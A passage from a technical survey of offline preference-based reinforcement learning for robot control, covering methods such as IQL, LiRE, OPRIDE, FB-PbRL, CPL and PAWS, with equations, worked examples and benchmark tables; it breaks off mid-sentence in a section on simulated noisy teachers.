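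Suppose that in one kind of state, half the recorded actions have a value of 10 and half have a value of 0. Then $V$ is 5 with $\tau = 0.5$, 7 with $\tau = 0.7$ and 9 with $\tau = 0.9$. If only a tenth of the actions have a value of 10, $V$ with $\tau = 0.9$ falls to 5, compared with a plain average of 1. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the value of the best recorded action, but the fit becomes harder. In continuous control the same state hardly ever occurs twice, so this method relies on the network giving similar values to nearby states.

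The critic then learns from $V$, using the ordinary squared error:

$$L_Q = \mathbb E\left[\left(\hat r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\right)^2\right]$$

Using two separate losses matters when the environment is stochastic. Fitting an expectile to the whole target would give a mediocre action a high value because it once had a lucky outcome. The squared error averages over random outcomes, and the expectile loss favors high values only across actions.

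Neither loss involves a policy. IQL extracts one by weighted imitation, which means maximising

$$\mathbb E\left[e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))}\,\log \pi(a\mid s)\right].$$

With $\beta = 3$, an action that is 0.5 better than $V$ gets a weight of 4.5, and one that is 0.5 worse gets 0.22. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore rescaled their locomotion rewards by the gap between the best and worst recorded returns. A learned reward needs a scaling convention even more, because an error-free teacher's answers do not determine its scale.

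IQL has the clearest advantage over conservative Q-learning, which deliberately lowers the values of unseen actions, when the dataset contains few or no complete solutions. In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot has to cross a maze, and the recordings for the larger mazes contain few or no good routes. The policy has to join parts of different runs, which researchers call stitching. With the true reward, IQL averaged 63.0 on the six AntMaze datasets, compared with 50.6 for conservative Q-learning and 16.7 for plain imitation. On nine locomotion datasets, IQL and conservative Q-learning scored almost the same, at 76.9 and 77.6.

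### From ranked demonstrations to chosen queries

Reward learning from recordings predates this pipeline. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) introduced T-REX, which takes demonstrations ranked from worst to best and fits a reward that reproduces the ranking. If faster runs rank higher, the learned reward may keep rising beyond the speed of the fastest demonstration, and reinforcement learning can then train a policy that exceeds that speed. T-REX significantly outperformed the demonstrator and still worked when the ranking contained modest errors. It could also learn without anyone ranking the runs, by using recordings of a slowly improving learner in the order they were made, since later runs are generally better.

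T-REX trained its policies with ordinary deep reinforcement learning, which can try new behaviour, whereas an offline learner can recombine recorded behaviour but has little basis for going beyond it.

OPRL added active query selection, using ensemble disagreement or information gain. In one test, the dataset held a million steps of a ball rolling between random points in a maze, and the scripted teacher's preferences were based on reaching one particular spot. In a small maze, ten queries chosen by disagreement gave 93.5% of the performance achieved with the true reward, while random queries gave 78.2%. In a larger maze with 15 queries, the figures were 86.4% and 71.6%. Random queries did better on a traffic-merging task, at 110.1% versus 89.0%. All these figures are averages of only three runs.

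Shin and colleagues also taught behaviours that no recording showed in full. One of them answered queries to make the ball circle an open maze anticlockwise. The dataset contained only trips between random points, and the offline algorithm combined pieces of these trips into a continuous orbit. All six participants in a user study also succeeded in teaching this behaviour. In another task, which used a cart with a pole, the dataset was 1,000 runs of random actions, in which the pole stayed balanced and in view for an average of 23 of 200 steps. The policy learned from these runs kept it balanced and in view for 111 steps.

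Each answer from a teacher can also yield more than one comparison. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents LiRE, which arranges segments in a ranked list and trains on all the pairs the list implies. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C presumably prefers A to C, so the teacher doesn't have to compare A with C. To place a new segment, a program can ask the teacher to compare it with the middle segment of the list, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Ranking 32 segments this way takes at most 129 answers and yields 496 ordered pairs. However, one wrong answer can put a segment in the wrong half and reverse many pairs.

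LiRE also changes the preference formula. A segment's strength is its score $S$ instead of the exponential of its score:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{S(\sigma^1)}{S(\sigma^1)+S(\sigma^2)}$$

Suppose each segment in a ranked list is preferred to the next one down with odds of two to one. The usual formula spaces their scores evenly, 0.69 apart, while the linear formula gives four such segments scores of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The gaps widen towards the top, which would explain why LiRE's rewards distinguished better between the most preferred segments. Both the lists and the linear formula improved success rates. With 500 and 1,000 answers on Meta-World recordings, LiRE clearly outperformed earlier methods on many tasks. One of those methods, SeqRank, also uses rankings but builds shorter lists.

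### Datasets that hardly need a reward

Before testing OPRL, Shin and colleagues checked whether a learned reward was necessary on the standard datasets. They replaced every reward with either zero or the dataset's average reward, then trained policies with advantage-weighted regression, which imitates actions with weights much as IQL does. The table shows some of the resulting returns. "Medium" recordings come from a partly trained policy, and "medium-replay" is the replay buffer from its training.

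| Dataset | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero reward everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 1,046 | 1,127 | 955 |
| Half-Cheetah, medium-replay | 4,138 | 3,935 | 3,830 |
| Small maze | 104 | 57 | 55 |
| Larger maze | 135 | 31 | 35 |

When every reward is zero, no action is better than any other, so all the imitation weights are equal and the algorithm copies the dataset. Copying works well enough if the recorded robot was already hopping. It fails in the mazes because trips to random places don't indicate which place the teacher wants.

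Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained Hopper policies with zero rewards, random rewards and the true rewards multiplied by −1. These policies often did much better than plain imitation, and sometimes better than policies trained on the true reward, so copying the data can't fully explain their performance.

Li and colleagues' explanation combines the caution of offline algorithms with the way people collect data. An offline algorithm treats whatever lies outside the dataset as bad, so in effect it maximises the given reward while keeping the robot to states and actions in the data. A Hopper recording normally stops when the robot falls, so the robot can stay within the data for long only by staying upright. They call this a survival instinct, and they proved that it leads to near-optimal behaviour if the data are suitably biased.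 But if the data favour something the user dislikes, even the right reward may not produce the right behaviour.

This helps to explain why Zhou and Biyik's more accurate reward models did not lead to better policies on the D4RL datasets. Another reason is that accuracy is an average over pairs of segments, whereas a policy depends on comparisons between actions recorded in similar states. A reward model can predict nearly every preference correctly and still overrate one recorded action that leads to a fall.

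A dataset that yields a good policy with a constant reward can still yield a bad one with another reward. Kim and colleagues' per-step reward network, for example, did very badly on one Hopper dataset. Li and colleagues also found that broad data raise the performance possible with the true reward but leave the policy more freedom to follow a wrong one. They recommend training on deliberately wrong rewards as well, to measure how much the dataset contributes by itself.

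### Ten answers per task

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, reduced the budget to ten queries by asking only about differences that could change the policy. OPRIDE trains several reward models and, for each one, a value function. It then looks for the two recorded segments that maximise

$$\left|\,\big(V_i(\sigma^1)-V_j(\sigma^1)\big)-\big(V_i(\sigma^2)-V_j(\sigma^2)\big)\right|$$

for some pair of value functions $i$ and $j$. If $V_i$ gives the two segments 10 and 4 while $V_j$ gives them 5 and 9, the result is 10. One value function then favours the first segment by 6 and the other favours the second by 4, so the teacher's answer will count against one of them. Suppose instead that the reward models disagree about two actions that both end the run at once, while other actions lead to states with high returns. Asking about rewards would send the teacher to the first two actions,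 although no good policy takes either. Hu and colleagues made much the same criticism of PEBBLE's queries.

OPRIDE's other addition deals with over-optimisation, in which a policy exploits the errors of an imperfect reward until its real performance suffers. The program lowers the discount factor where the value estimates disagree most, typically to 0.7 for 30% of each batch. A next state valued at 5 then adds 3.5 to the critic's target, instead of the 4.95 it would add at a discount factor of 0.99. Lowering the discount factor makes the target more cautious only if values are positive, because shrinking a negative value raises it. The method therefore depends on the constant added to the reward, which pairwise comparisons do not determine.

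The next table gives normalised returns on Meta-World tasks after ten queries. IDRL is an earlier method that chooses queries to help identify the best policy. Every method used IQL for the final training, and each average is over five runs. The zero-reward column comes from a separate test on some of the same tasks.

| Task | Zero reward | OPRL | Preference Transformer | IDRL | LiRE | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
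| Lever pull | – | 63.2 | 49.2 | 33.1 | 51.2 | 51.8 |
| Peg insertion | – | 3.5 | 16.8 | 67.4 | 63.1 | 79.0 |
| Plate slide | – | 77.4 | 4.9 | 79.6 | 68.3 | 79.9 |
| Push | 57.5 | 10.6 | 16.7 | 30.7 | 45.5 | 59.1 |
| Push back | – | 0.8 | 1.1 | 14.0 | 13.2 | 17.7 |
| Push past wall | 81.9 | 7.4 | 74.8 | 89.2 | 90.2 | 102.2 |
| Reach | – | 63.5 | 82.0 | 75.8 | 85.4 | 88.0 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 34.3 | 51.3 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 45.4 |
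| Sweep into | – | 37.1 | 9.8 | 63.1 | 62.9 | 71.6 |
| Sweep | 29.0 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 73.0 | 71.3 | 78.5 |

The scores in the OPRIDE column average 67.3 (the paper prints 65.3), compared with 60.5 for LiRE and 57.0 for IDRL. OPRIDE has a smaller lead on AntMaze, where it averages 56.8, compared with 52.8 for IDRL and 50.4 for Preference Transformer.

The choice of queries accounts for much of OPRIDE's advantage on some tasks. When Yang, Hu and colleagues kept the discount rule but chose queries by reward disagreement, the score fell from 78.5 to 18.2 for sweeping, but only from 88.0 to 86.6 for reaching. Lowering the discount factor only to 0.95, rather than to 0.7, also reduced scores, for example from 93.3 to 70.9 for picking objects from a bin. On a hammering task, OPRIDE's score rose from 50.3 with ten queries to 75.9 with 20, but only to 79.9 with 100.

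The zero-reward scores make the table harder to interpret. On the push task, a reward with no information scored 57.5, which is within the margin of error of OPRIDE and above every other method. But IQL with zero rewards should amount to plain imitation, which scored 1.2 on this task in the same paper, so the two scores are hard to reconcile. The sweeping task is better evidence for OPRIDE, because a zero reward scored 29.0 there. Only 50 of the 1,000 runs in each dataset came directly from a noisy version of a hand-written controller. The rest mixed in random actions most of the time, which makes imitation less effective.

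A person can answer ten questions in under a minute, but OPRIDE updates its rewards and value functions after each answer to choose the next query, so the teacher has to wait between questions. These updates also make the pipeline somewhat less simple, although the final policy still trains on one set of labels.

### Learning what can happen before learning what is wanted

Most of the information in a dataset is about the effects of the robot's actions, which can be learned without preferences. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) learn these effects first. Their method, FB-PbRL, estimates how much discounted time a policy will spend in each future state. The policy's value is the sum of these times, each multiplied by the state's reward, so the same estimates work for any reward function.

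A table of every possible future would be far too large, so the method uses two networks. The backward network turns a state into a vector $B(s)$ of a few hundred numbers. The forward network produces a vector $F(s,a,z)$, where $z$ is a vector that identifies the task. Training on the unlabelled recordings makes the product of $F(s,a,z)$ and $B(s')$ match the time spent in $s'$. The value of an action is then

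$$Q(s,a) = F(s,a,z)^{\top} z,$$

and the policy for a new task requires only the right $z$. To find it, the program averages $B$ over each segment to get vectors $b_1$ and $b_2$, and fits $z$ to the teacher's answers:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{e^{z^{\top} b_1}}{e^{z^{\top} b_1} + e^{z^{\top} b_2}}$$

Under the assumptions of Yang, Hsu and colleagues, $z^{\top}B(s)$ is the reward for state $s$, although they describe the method as doing without a reward model. It may be clearer to think of it as a Bradley–Terry model whose features are learned in advance, so that the teacher is needed only for the last few hundred weights. A second stage adjusts both networks and the policy around the chosen $z$.

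The test of the method used 2,000 scripted answers per task and recordings of robots that had explored in search of novelty, with no assigned task. Each row of the table shows the average score over four tasks, out of a maximum of 1,000.

| Robot | OPRL | LiRE | FB-PbRL, fitting $z$ only | FB-PbRL, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 276 | 313 | 424 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 | 233 | 533 | 763 |
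| Quadruped | 631 | 379 | 663 | 847 |
| Point mass | 337 | 102 | 69 | 571 |

Better use of the preference answers explains only part of these gains. When Yang, Hsu and colleagues used an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward with the same forward–backward training, it scored 601 on Walker. Most of the lead over OPRL therefore comes from a different way of learning the policy that is better suited to recordings of aimless behavior. On the quadruped, the full method lost only about 10% of its performance when the budget fell from 2,000 pairs to 200.

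With human labels, the gap between FB-PbRL and LiRE varied by task. On a button-pressing task, FB-PbRL succeeded 71.2% of the time and LiRE 70.0%. On a dataset of a robot hand turning a pen, FB-PbRL scored 70.2 and LiRE 4.5. The pen labels were fixed in advance, but LiRE depends on segments that appear in several comparisons.

### What the recordings have to contain

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work out how much data offline learning needs when each whole run has only one label, such as its total score. For runs of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out logarithms, the number of runs that suffices for a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best total reward is about

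$$n \approx \frac{H^4\, C}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Doubling the length of the runs multiplies the data requirement by 16, or by 4 if the tolerated shortfall also doubles. The requirement has one more factor of $H$ than when learning from a reward at every step, and no algorithm can avoid this extra factor in general. Ren and Xie's hardest examples have only two actions and no randomness in the environment, so the difficulty comes entirely from combining $H$ rewards into one number. Replacing scores with Bradley–Terry preferences between runs leaves the dependence on $H$ and $C$ unchanged, apart from constants.

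The result assumes that the teacher judges by total reward. If a run counts as good only when every step succeeds, any offline method may need a number of runs that grows like $2^H$, which exceeds a million at 20 steps. A teacher who rejects a run for one mistake comes close to this case. Comparing short segments should be easier, since each has fewer steps that could fail, but the theorem covers only whole runs.

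The coefficient $C$ measures coverage. It compares how often the best policy $\pi^*$ visits each state and action with how often the policy that made the recordings, $\mu$, visited them, and takes the worst case:

$$C = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d_h^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{d_h^{\mu}(s,a)}$$

Here $d_h$ is the probability of being in state $s$ and taking action $a$ at step $h$. If the best policy makes a certain move in 10% of its runs but only 0.1% of the recorded runs contain it, $C$ is at least 100. If no recorded run contains it, $C$ is infinite and there is no guarantee.

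More preference answers can't make up for missing recordings. For a theoretical version of OPRIDE, Yang, Hu and colleagues bound the policy's shortfall by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks like $\sqrt{C/N}$, where $N$ is the size of the dataset and $C$ depends on its coverage. The second shrinks like $\sqrt{1/K}$, where $K$ is the number of queries. Four times as many queries halve the second term but don't change the first. If the queries must come from the dataset, the bound has a third term, which also depends on coverage and doesn't shrink with $K$.

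The point-mass task shows the same limit in practice. FB-PbRL scored 927 when the goal was the top left corner and 6 when it was the bottom right, which hardly appears in the recordings. Five methods that received the true reward instead of preferences also did poorly there, with a best average of 236 and large differences between runs.

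## Learning the policy without a separate reward model

A reward model adds a step between the teacher's answers and the policy, and any errors in the model carry over to the policy. In their FB-PbRL work, Yang and colleagues fitted an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward to two Walker tasks. The predicted rewards bunched in the middle of the range and missed much of the true reward's structure, and the resulting policies earned much less reward than policies chosen with the true reward. Methods in the fourth family skip the separate reward model. Several also start from a different theory of what people judge when they compare two clips.

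### Judging decisions instead of rewards

The usual formula assumes that people compare the total reward in two segments. In the regret model of Knox and colleagues, people instead judge how good the decisions were. A segment's regret adds up how much value each action gives away:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the values under the best possible policy. Their difference, $A^* = Q^* - V^*$, is the optimal advantage, which is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any worse one. The chance of preferring a segment is still a logistic function, but now of the difference in regret:

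$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{regret}(\sigma^2)-\text{regret}(\sigma^1))}}$$

Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. Two clips start five steps from the goal and last two steps each. The robot ends three steps from the goal in one clip and seven steps away in the other. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that the teacher is equally likely to choose either.

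When actions have deterministic outcomes, regret is the value of the starting state minus the sum of the rewards collected and the value of the final state. Walking towards the goal has a regret of $-5-(-2-3)=0$, and walking away has a regret of $-5-(-2-7)=4$. The regret model therefore predicts that the teacher chooses the first clip 98% of the time.

The two models can also predict opposite preferences. Knox and colleagues describe two clips, one in which a car speeds towards a brick wall and the clip ends just before the crash, and another in which a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The summed-reward model predicts that people will prefer the first clip, because the scrape lowers the total reward in the second and the crash happens after the first ends.

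Regret also resolves two ambiguities that summed rewards leave open. If a gamble is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10, an error-free teacher who judges decisions approves of gambling whenever the prize exceeds 10, even in a clip that shows a loss. The teacher's answers therefore distinguish a prize of 9 from one of 11. The answers also change when adding a constant to every step's reward changes which actions are best. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited answers based on regret always determine the set of optimal policies.

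To test which model describes people better, the researchers had 50 people compare clips of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid, which gave 1,812 usable answers. Predicting 50% every time gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.69. The summed-reward model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of roughly 54% and 57% for the person's actual answer. Rewards fitted under the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often when training sets were small, but both models did so when they were large.

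The improvement in prediction is real but modest, and the experiment used a grid with only four moves. Judging regret also requires some idea of the best behaviour. Knox and colleagues deliberately made the best route hard to see, but the best behaviour is even harder to identify in Hopper, where the choice is between torques that the video doesn't show. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people consider where a clip starts and ends, but weaker evidence that they judge regret in continuous control.

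### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people answer according to regret, the usual fitting procedure estimates the optimal advantage, and researchers then use the estimate as a reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) examined the effects of this mistake in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*.

Using a perfect estimate of the advantage as the reward doesn't change the best policy. The best action in every state earns zero and all others earn less, so the highest possible return is zero, and a policy achieves it only by always taking the best action. This holds for any discount factor. The advantage is the original reward after potential shaping, with $V^*(s)$ as the number assigned to each state. The shaping moves the long-term consequences of an action into its immediate reward, which makes learning easier. In 100 small grid worlds, a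 standard algorithm learned faster from an estimated advantage than from the true reward.

However, estimates contain errors, and comparisons still do not determine the additive constant. If the estimates along some loop that returns the robot to the same state add up to a positive total, a policy that maximises the undiscounted total will repeat the loop forever instead of finishing the task. If every loop has a negative total, the policy will end the episode even when continuing would be better.

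Reinforcement learning isn't necessary here, because the robot can take the action with the highest estimated advantage. Knox and colleagues compared this method with reinforcement learning on the same estimate in 1,080 grid-world runs. The results differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those, the sign of the best loop's total estimated advantage predicted which approach would do better.

These results may explain why methods based on summed rewards work well even if people judge by regret. They also suggest a simpler method, which is to choose the action with the highest advantage. This is easiest when there are only a few possible actions. A robot with continuous torques would have to search for the best action at every step.

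### Contrastive preference learning

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid that search by making the policy itself represent the advantage. Their method, CPL, relies on maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the framework behind SAC, which rewards the policy for staying random:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\alpha\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

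The best policy then gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}$. Probabilities must add up to 1, so this expression has to be divided by its total over all actions, which is $e^{V^*(s)/\alpha}$. The result is

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\alpha} = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s).$$

(The values here include the bonus for randomness, so the best action's advantage is not exactly zero.) CPL puts this expression into the regret model. The score of a segment becomes

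$$S_\pi(\sigma)=\sum_t\gamma^t\,\alpha\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t),$$

and the predicted chance of preferring $\sigma^1$ is the logistic function of $S_\pi(\sigma^1)-S_\pi(\sigma^2)$. Training minimises the usual cross-entropy loss, but the network it adjusts is the policy. CPL needs neither a reward model nor a critic.

Ignoring the discount, suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the log-probabilities of the actions add up to −60 in the preferred segment and −70 in the rejected one. The scores are −6 and −7, so the predicted probability of the observed preference is 0.731 and the loss is 0.313. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred segment's actions more likely relative to the rejected segment's.

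CPL also removes the unknown constant, because adding the same number to every log-probability would mean the probabilities no longer add up to 1. Hejna and colleagues proved that CPL recovers the optimal policy from unlimited answers if people answer according to the regret model.

When the teacher has given few answers, the policy can give high probability to actions that nobody has compared. Suppose there are three actions, and the teacher has compared only the first two and chosen each equally often. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 both fit these answers perfectly. For Hopper, the third action might be a burst of torque that throws it onto its back.

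CPL therefore multiplies the rejected segment's score by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With $\lambda=0.5$, the scores in the example become −6 and −3.5, and the loss is 2.58. If both sums of log-probabilities rise by 20, the scores become −4 and −2.5 and the loss falls to 1.70. The plain loss would be 0.313 in both cases. The adjustment thus favours policies that give more probability to recorded actions, including rejected ones.

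Another variant measures each log-probability relative to a policy that imitates the recordings. If both segments are single steps from the same state, this variant becomes direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training chatbots. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on the same variant for safe offline learning.

### How well CPL works

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six Meta-World tasks, using recordings from policies that succeeded about half the time. A scripted teacher compared 64-step segments by their estimated regret. The main baseline, P-IQL, fits a reward function to these comparisons and then trains a policy with IQL. With 10,000 comparisons and numerical states, CPL did better than earlier methods on five of the six tasks. With camera images, CPL and P-IQL performed about equally on most tasks.

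With image inputs, CPL also trained faster than P-IQL (10.2 hours versus 16.5) and used fewer parameters (2.1 million versus 9.6 million). CPL did better than copying only the best recorded runs, so it was doing more than imitation.

CPL had a larger advantage when the teacher compared every pair among 2,500 segments, a total of 3.1 million comparisons. A person could rank the segments instead, but even an ideal sorting procedure would need about 24,600 answers, or at least 20 hours of work at three to five seconds each.

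Hejna and colleagues also used the human answers that Kim and colleagues had collected for Preference Transformer, 100 or 500 per dataset. The table shows the normalised scores.

| Dataset | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |

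CPL averages 84.8, compared with 80.1 for P-IQL and 88.1 for Preference Transformer. Hejna and colleagues suggest that CPL did badly on the last dataset because one person labelled it using rules planned in advance, which may not match the regret model.

Because they had so few human answers, the researchers first trained a classifier to predict which of two whole segments a person would prefer, then used it to label many more pairs. CPL therefore needed a second model here, although the classifier gives no reward for individual steps.

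### Keeping a critic, and other alternatives

In *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023), Hejna and Sadigh drop the reward network but keep a critic. A critic normally learns $Q$ from the reward. Their method, IPL, reverses the calculation and works out which reward the critic's values imply:

$$\hat r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E\left[V(s')\right]$$

If the critic values an action at 5.75 and the next state at 5, with a discount factor of 0.99, the implied reward is $5.75-4.95=0.8$. IPL trains the critic so that these implied rewards agree with the teacher's answers. It also moves the critic towards the values of the best policy for those rewards.

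On robotics benchmarks, IPL was competitive with methods that used two to ten times as many parameters. However, the implied reward changes as the policy improves, which sometimes makes training less stable than with a fixed reward.

*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) introduces DPPO, which scores the policy directly. A policy gets a high score if it agrees more closely with preferred segments than with rejected ones. Like CPL in the test with human answers, DPPO uses a classifier to label extra pairs from a larger dataset. With human labels, it matched or outperformed existing methods, and on high-dimensional tasks it outperformed offline reinforcement learning with the true reward.

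OPPO, from *Beyond Reward* (2023), represents each recorded run by a short vector and trains one policy that takes such a vector as an extra input, so different vectors produce different behaviour. It uses the teacher's answers to find the best vector, through a loss that pulls it towards the vectors of preferred runs and away from those of rejected ones. FB-PbRL later used a similar idea, with vectors learned from the effects of actions.

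### PAWS: weighting whole segments

PAWS (Taranovic et al., ICML 2026) falls between these methods and ordinary reward learning. It trains a separate network, but this network estimates an advantage instead of a reward. The policy learns from these estimates by weighted imitation, without a critic.

The advantage network $A_\phi$ is fitted to the answers with the usual logistic formula, using the sum of its outputs over each segment. The policy then maximises

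$$\sum_{\sigma}\, e^{A_\phi(\sigma)/\eta}\sum_{(s,a)\in\sigma}\log\pi(a\mid s),$$

where $A_\phi(\sigma)$ is the segment's total advantage. IQL also weights actions in this way, but it gives each action its own weight. PAWS gives every action in a segment the same weight, so it never has to decide which step deserves the credit.

The setting $\eta$ controls how selective the imitation is. Suppose four segments have advantages of 2, 1, 0 and −1. With $\eta=1$, their weights are 7.4, 2.7, 1 and 0.4, and the best segment dominates. With $\eta=10$, the weights range only from 1.2 to 0.9. PAWS chooses $\eta$ by setting an effective number of segments,

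$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2},$$

where $p_i$ is segment $i$'s share of the total weight. This number is 2.1 in the first case and almost 4 in the second. Taranovic and colleagues set it to 10% of the data for Meta-World and 30% for locomotion.

#### Results on ten Meta-World tasks

For each task, they recorded four versions of a SAC policy, ranging from poor to nearly perfect. The scripted teacher preferred segments whose actions were more probable under the best version. The table shows average success rates over ten tasks, with ten runs per task.

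| Method | 50 preferences | 500 preferences |
|---|---|---|
| PAWS, transformer | 51.6% | 78.2% |
| PAWS, per-step network | 50.8% | 78.3% |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1% | 73.5% |
| P-IQL | 48.9% | 70.7% |
| CPL | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| CPL, relative to an imitating policy | 42.1% | 67.3% |
| IPL | 45.7% | 59.8% |
| Behaviour cloning | 46.2% | 57.3% |

PAWS has a clear lead with 500 preferences, but with 50 it is only 1.5 points ahead of Preference Transformer. On some tasks it then does worse than behaviour cloning, which copies the recordings and ignores the preferences. On drawer opening, for example, the transformer version of PAWS succeeded 44% of the time and cloning 54%. CPL and IPL did worse than cloning on average.

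CPL's poor result is surprising because the teacher's labels suited it. The recordings came from SAC, where log-probabilities correspond to advantages, so the teacher judged segments by almost the same quantity that CPL uses to score them. CPL may have done poorly because it lowers the probability of rejected actions, which may push a policy trained on little data towards untested actions. PAWS, by contrast, only imitates recorded actions, some more strongly than others. P-IQL and Preference Transformer did well, which fits the finding that an advantage still works when mistaken for a reward.

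On four locomotion tasks, at least one version of PAWS had the highest average return with both budgets. Taranovic and colleagues say that both versions beat every baseline throughout, but their reported scores include exceptions. With 500 preferences on Hopper, for instance, the transformer version scored 563 and P-IQL scored 571.

#### Whole segments or single steps

Taranovic and colleagues tested PAWS with a weight for each step instead of each segment. With 500 preferences, success fell from 78% to 67% for the per-step network and from 78% to 63% for the transformer. With 50 preferences, it fell from 51% to 40% for the per-step network and from 52% to 44% for the transformer. Without segment weights, PAWS would have scored lower than both P-IQL and Preference Transformer. In another test, they kept the advantage network fixed and shortened the segments used to train the policy. Success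 fell from 78.2% with 64-step segments to 64.3% with eight-step segments.

These results depend on how the data were made. Each segment came from a single version of the policy, so its actions were usually all fairly good or all fairly bad. If a Hopper clip contains a stumble followed by an excellent flip, PAWS imitates both equally. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge this and expect per-step weights to work better when good and bad actions are mixed at random. They argue that their data are more realistic because a skilled operator tends to perform well throughout. That seems right for recordings by people of differing skill, but less so for a robot still learning a difficult movement.

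#### Human answers

Ten people who weren't authors each compared 50 pairs for two tasks, and each run used one person's answers. On door opening, the per-step version of PAWS succeeded 86.0% of the time, compared with 76.9% for Preference Transformer, 73.6% for cloning and 55.6% for CPL. After a strict correction for multiple tests, PAWS was significantly better than every method except Preference Transformer. On button pressing, the two PAWS versions scored 57.2% and 56.2%, and Preference Transformer scored 55.2%, which is too close to establish a difference.

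#### Limits of the comparison

Taranovic and colleagues evaluated each Meta-World policy repeatedly during training, smoothed the results over eight evaluations and reported the highest value, as in the CPL experiments. Someone learning from a fixed dataset couldn't find this peak without running the robot many times and measuring its success. The scores therefore overstate what a user could expect from training to the end, and they favour methods whose performance rises and then falls.

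The larger budget also included more recorded behaviour as well as more answers. Cloning ignores the answers, so its rise from 46% to 57% must come from the extra behaviour. The methods also had no large unlabelled dataset, which removes one of the main benefits of a reward model, its ability to label behaviour nobody has compared.

DPPO needs such a dataset, and without one it did worse than every other method. With 500 preferences, it succeeded 9% of the time at sweeping an object into a hole and 1% of the time at inserting a peg. These results are weak evidence of how well it performs under the conditions it was designed for.

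### What a reward model is still good for

Training the policy directly means fewer networks and fewer settings to tune. In the CPL experiments, P-IQL sometimes did worse with more comparisons per segment. Hejna and colleagues traced this to its reward network, which no longer fitted the answers because they had tuned its settings for 10,000 comparisons. CPL avoids this problem because it has no reward network.

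But a reward can be reused when the robot changes. If Hopper gets a heavier leg, the best torques for a backflip change, and so do the advantages of every action. A reward for rotating and landing upright could stay the same, and reinforcement learning could find the new torques without more human comparisons. A CPL policy would need new recordings and comparisons.

A reward is also easier to inspect than an advantage. The advantage compares actions within a state, so the best way to get up from the floor and the best move in mid-flip both have an advantage of about zero. An engineer can't tell from these numbers that the teacher wants Hopper in the air. IPL is easier to inspect because an engineer can calculate the implied reward for any recorded step, though errors in the critic carry over to that reward.

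The greatest disadvantage of learning without a reward model is that the robot cannot practise. Hopper could practise its 2017 backflip for a long time with few human answers because the reward model scored behaviour that no person had seen. CPL learns only from segments that a person or a classifier has compared. Hejna and colleagues suggest an online version that collects new comparisons as the policy improves, but this would use more of the teacher's time. The lack of practice may not matter to a laboratory that has good recordings of a robot walking and wants a smoother gait. But if the goal is a backflip and the recordings contain none, CPL has no suitable actions to make more likely, whereas a robot with a reward model can keep trying until it discovers them.

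## Wrong, noisy and machine-made labels

Most of the results so far come from scripted teachers that never make mistakes, unlike people and the AI models that researchers now use in their place to answer some queries.

### Scripted teachers with human failings

Lee and colleagues built a scripted teacher for B-Pref that can imitate several human failings. They started with an error-free version and changed one thing at a time.

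| Teacher | How it answers | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free | Prefers the segment with the higher total reward | – |
| Random choice | Chooses at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities | $\beta = 1$ |
| Mistakes | Reverses the correct answer at random | 10% of answers |
| Short-sighted | Gives earlier steps less weight | Factor of 0.9 per step |
| Skipping | Discards the query if both segments are poor | Both below 10% of the average |
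| Ties | Calls a tie if the two totals are close | Within 10% of the average |

The average in the last two rows is the reward the current policy typically earns over a segment of that length, so the thresholds rise as the robot improves. The short-sighted teacher mostly judges the end of a segment. In a 50-step segment, the last ten steps carry 65% of the weight.

The random teacher prefers the first segment with probability

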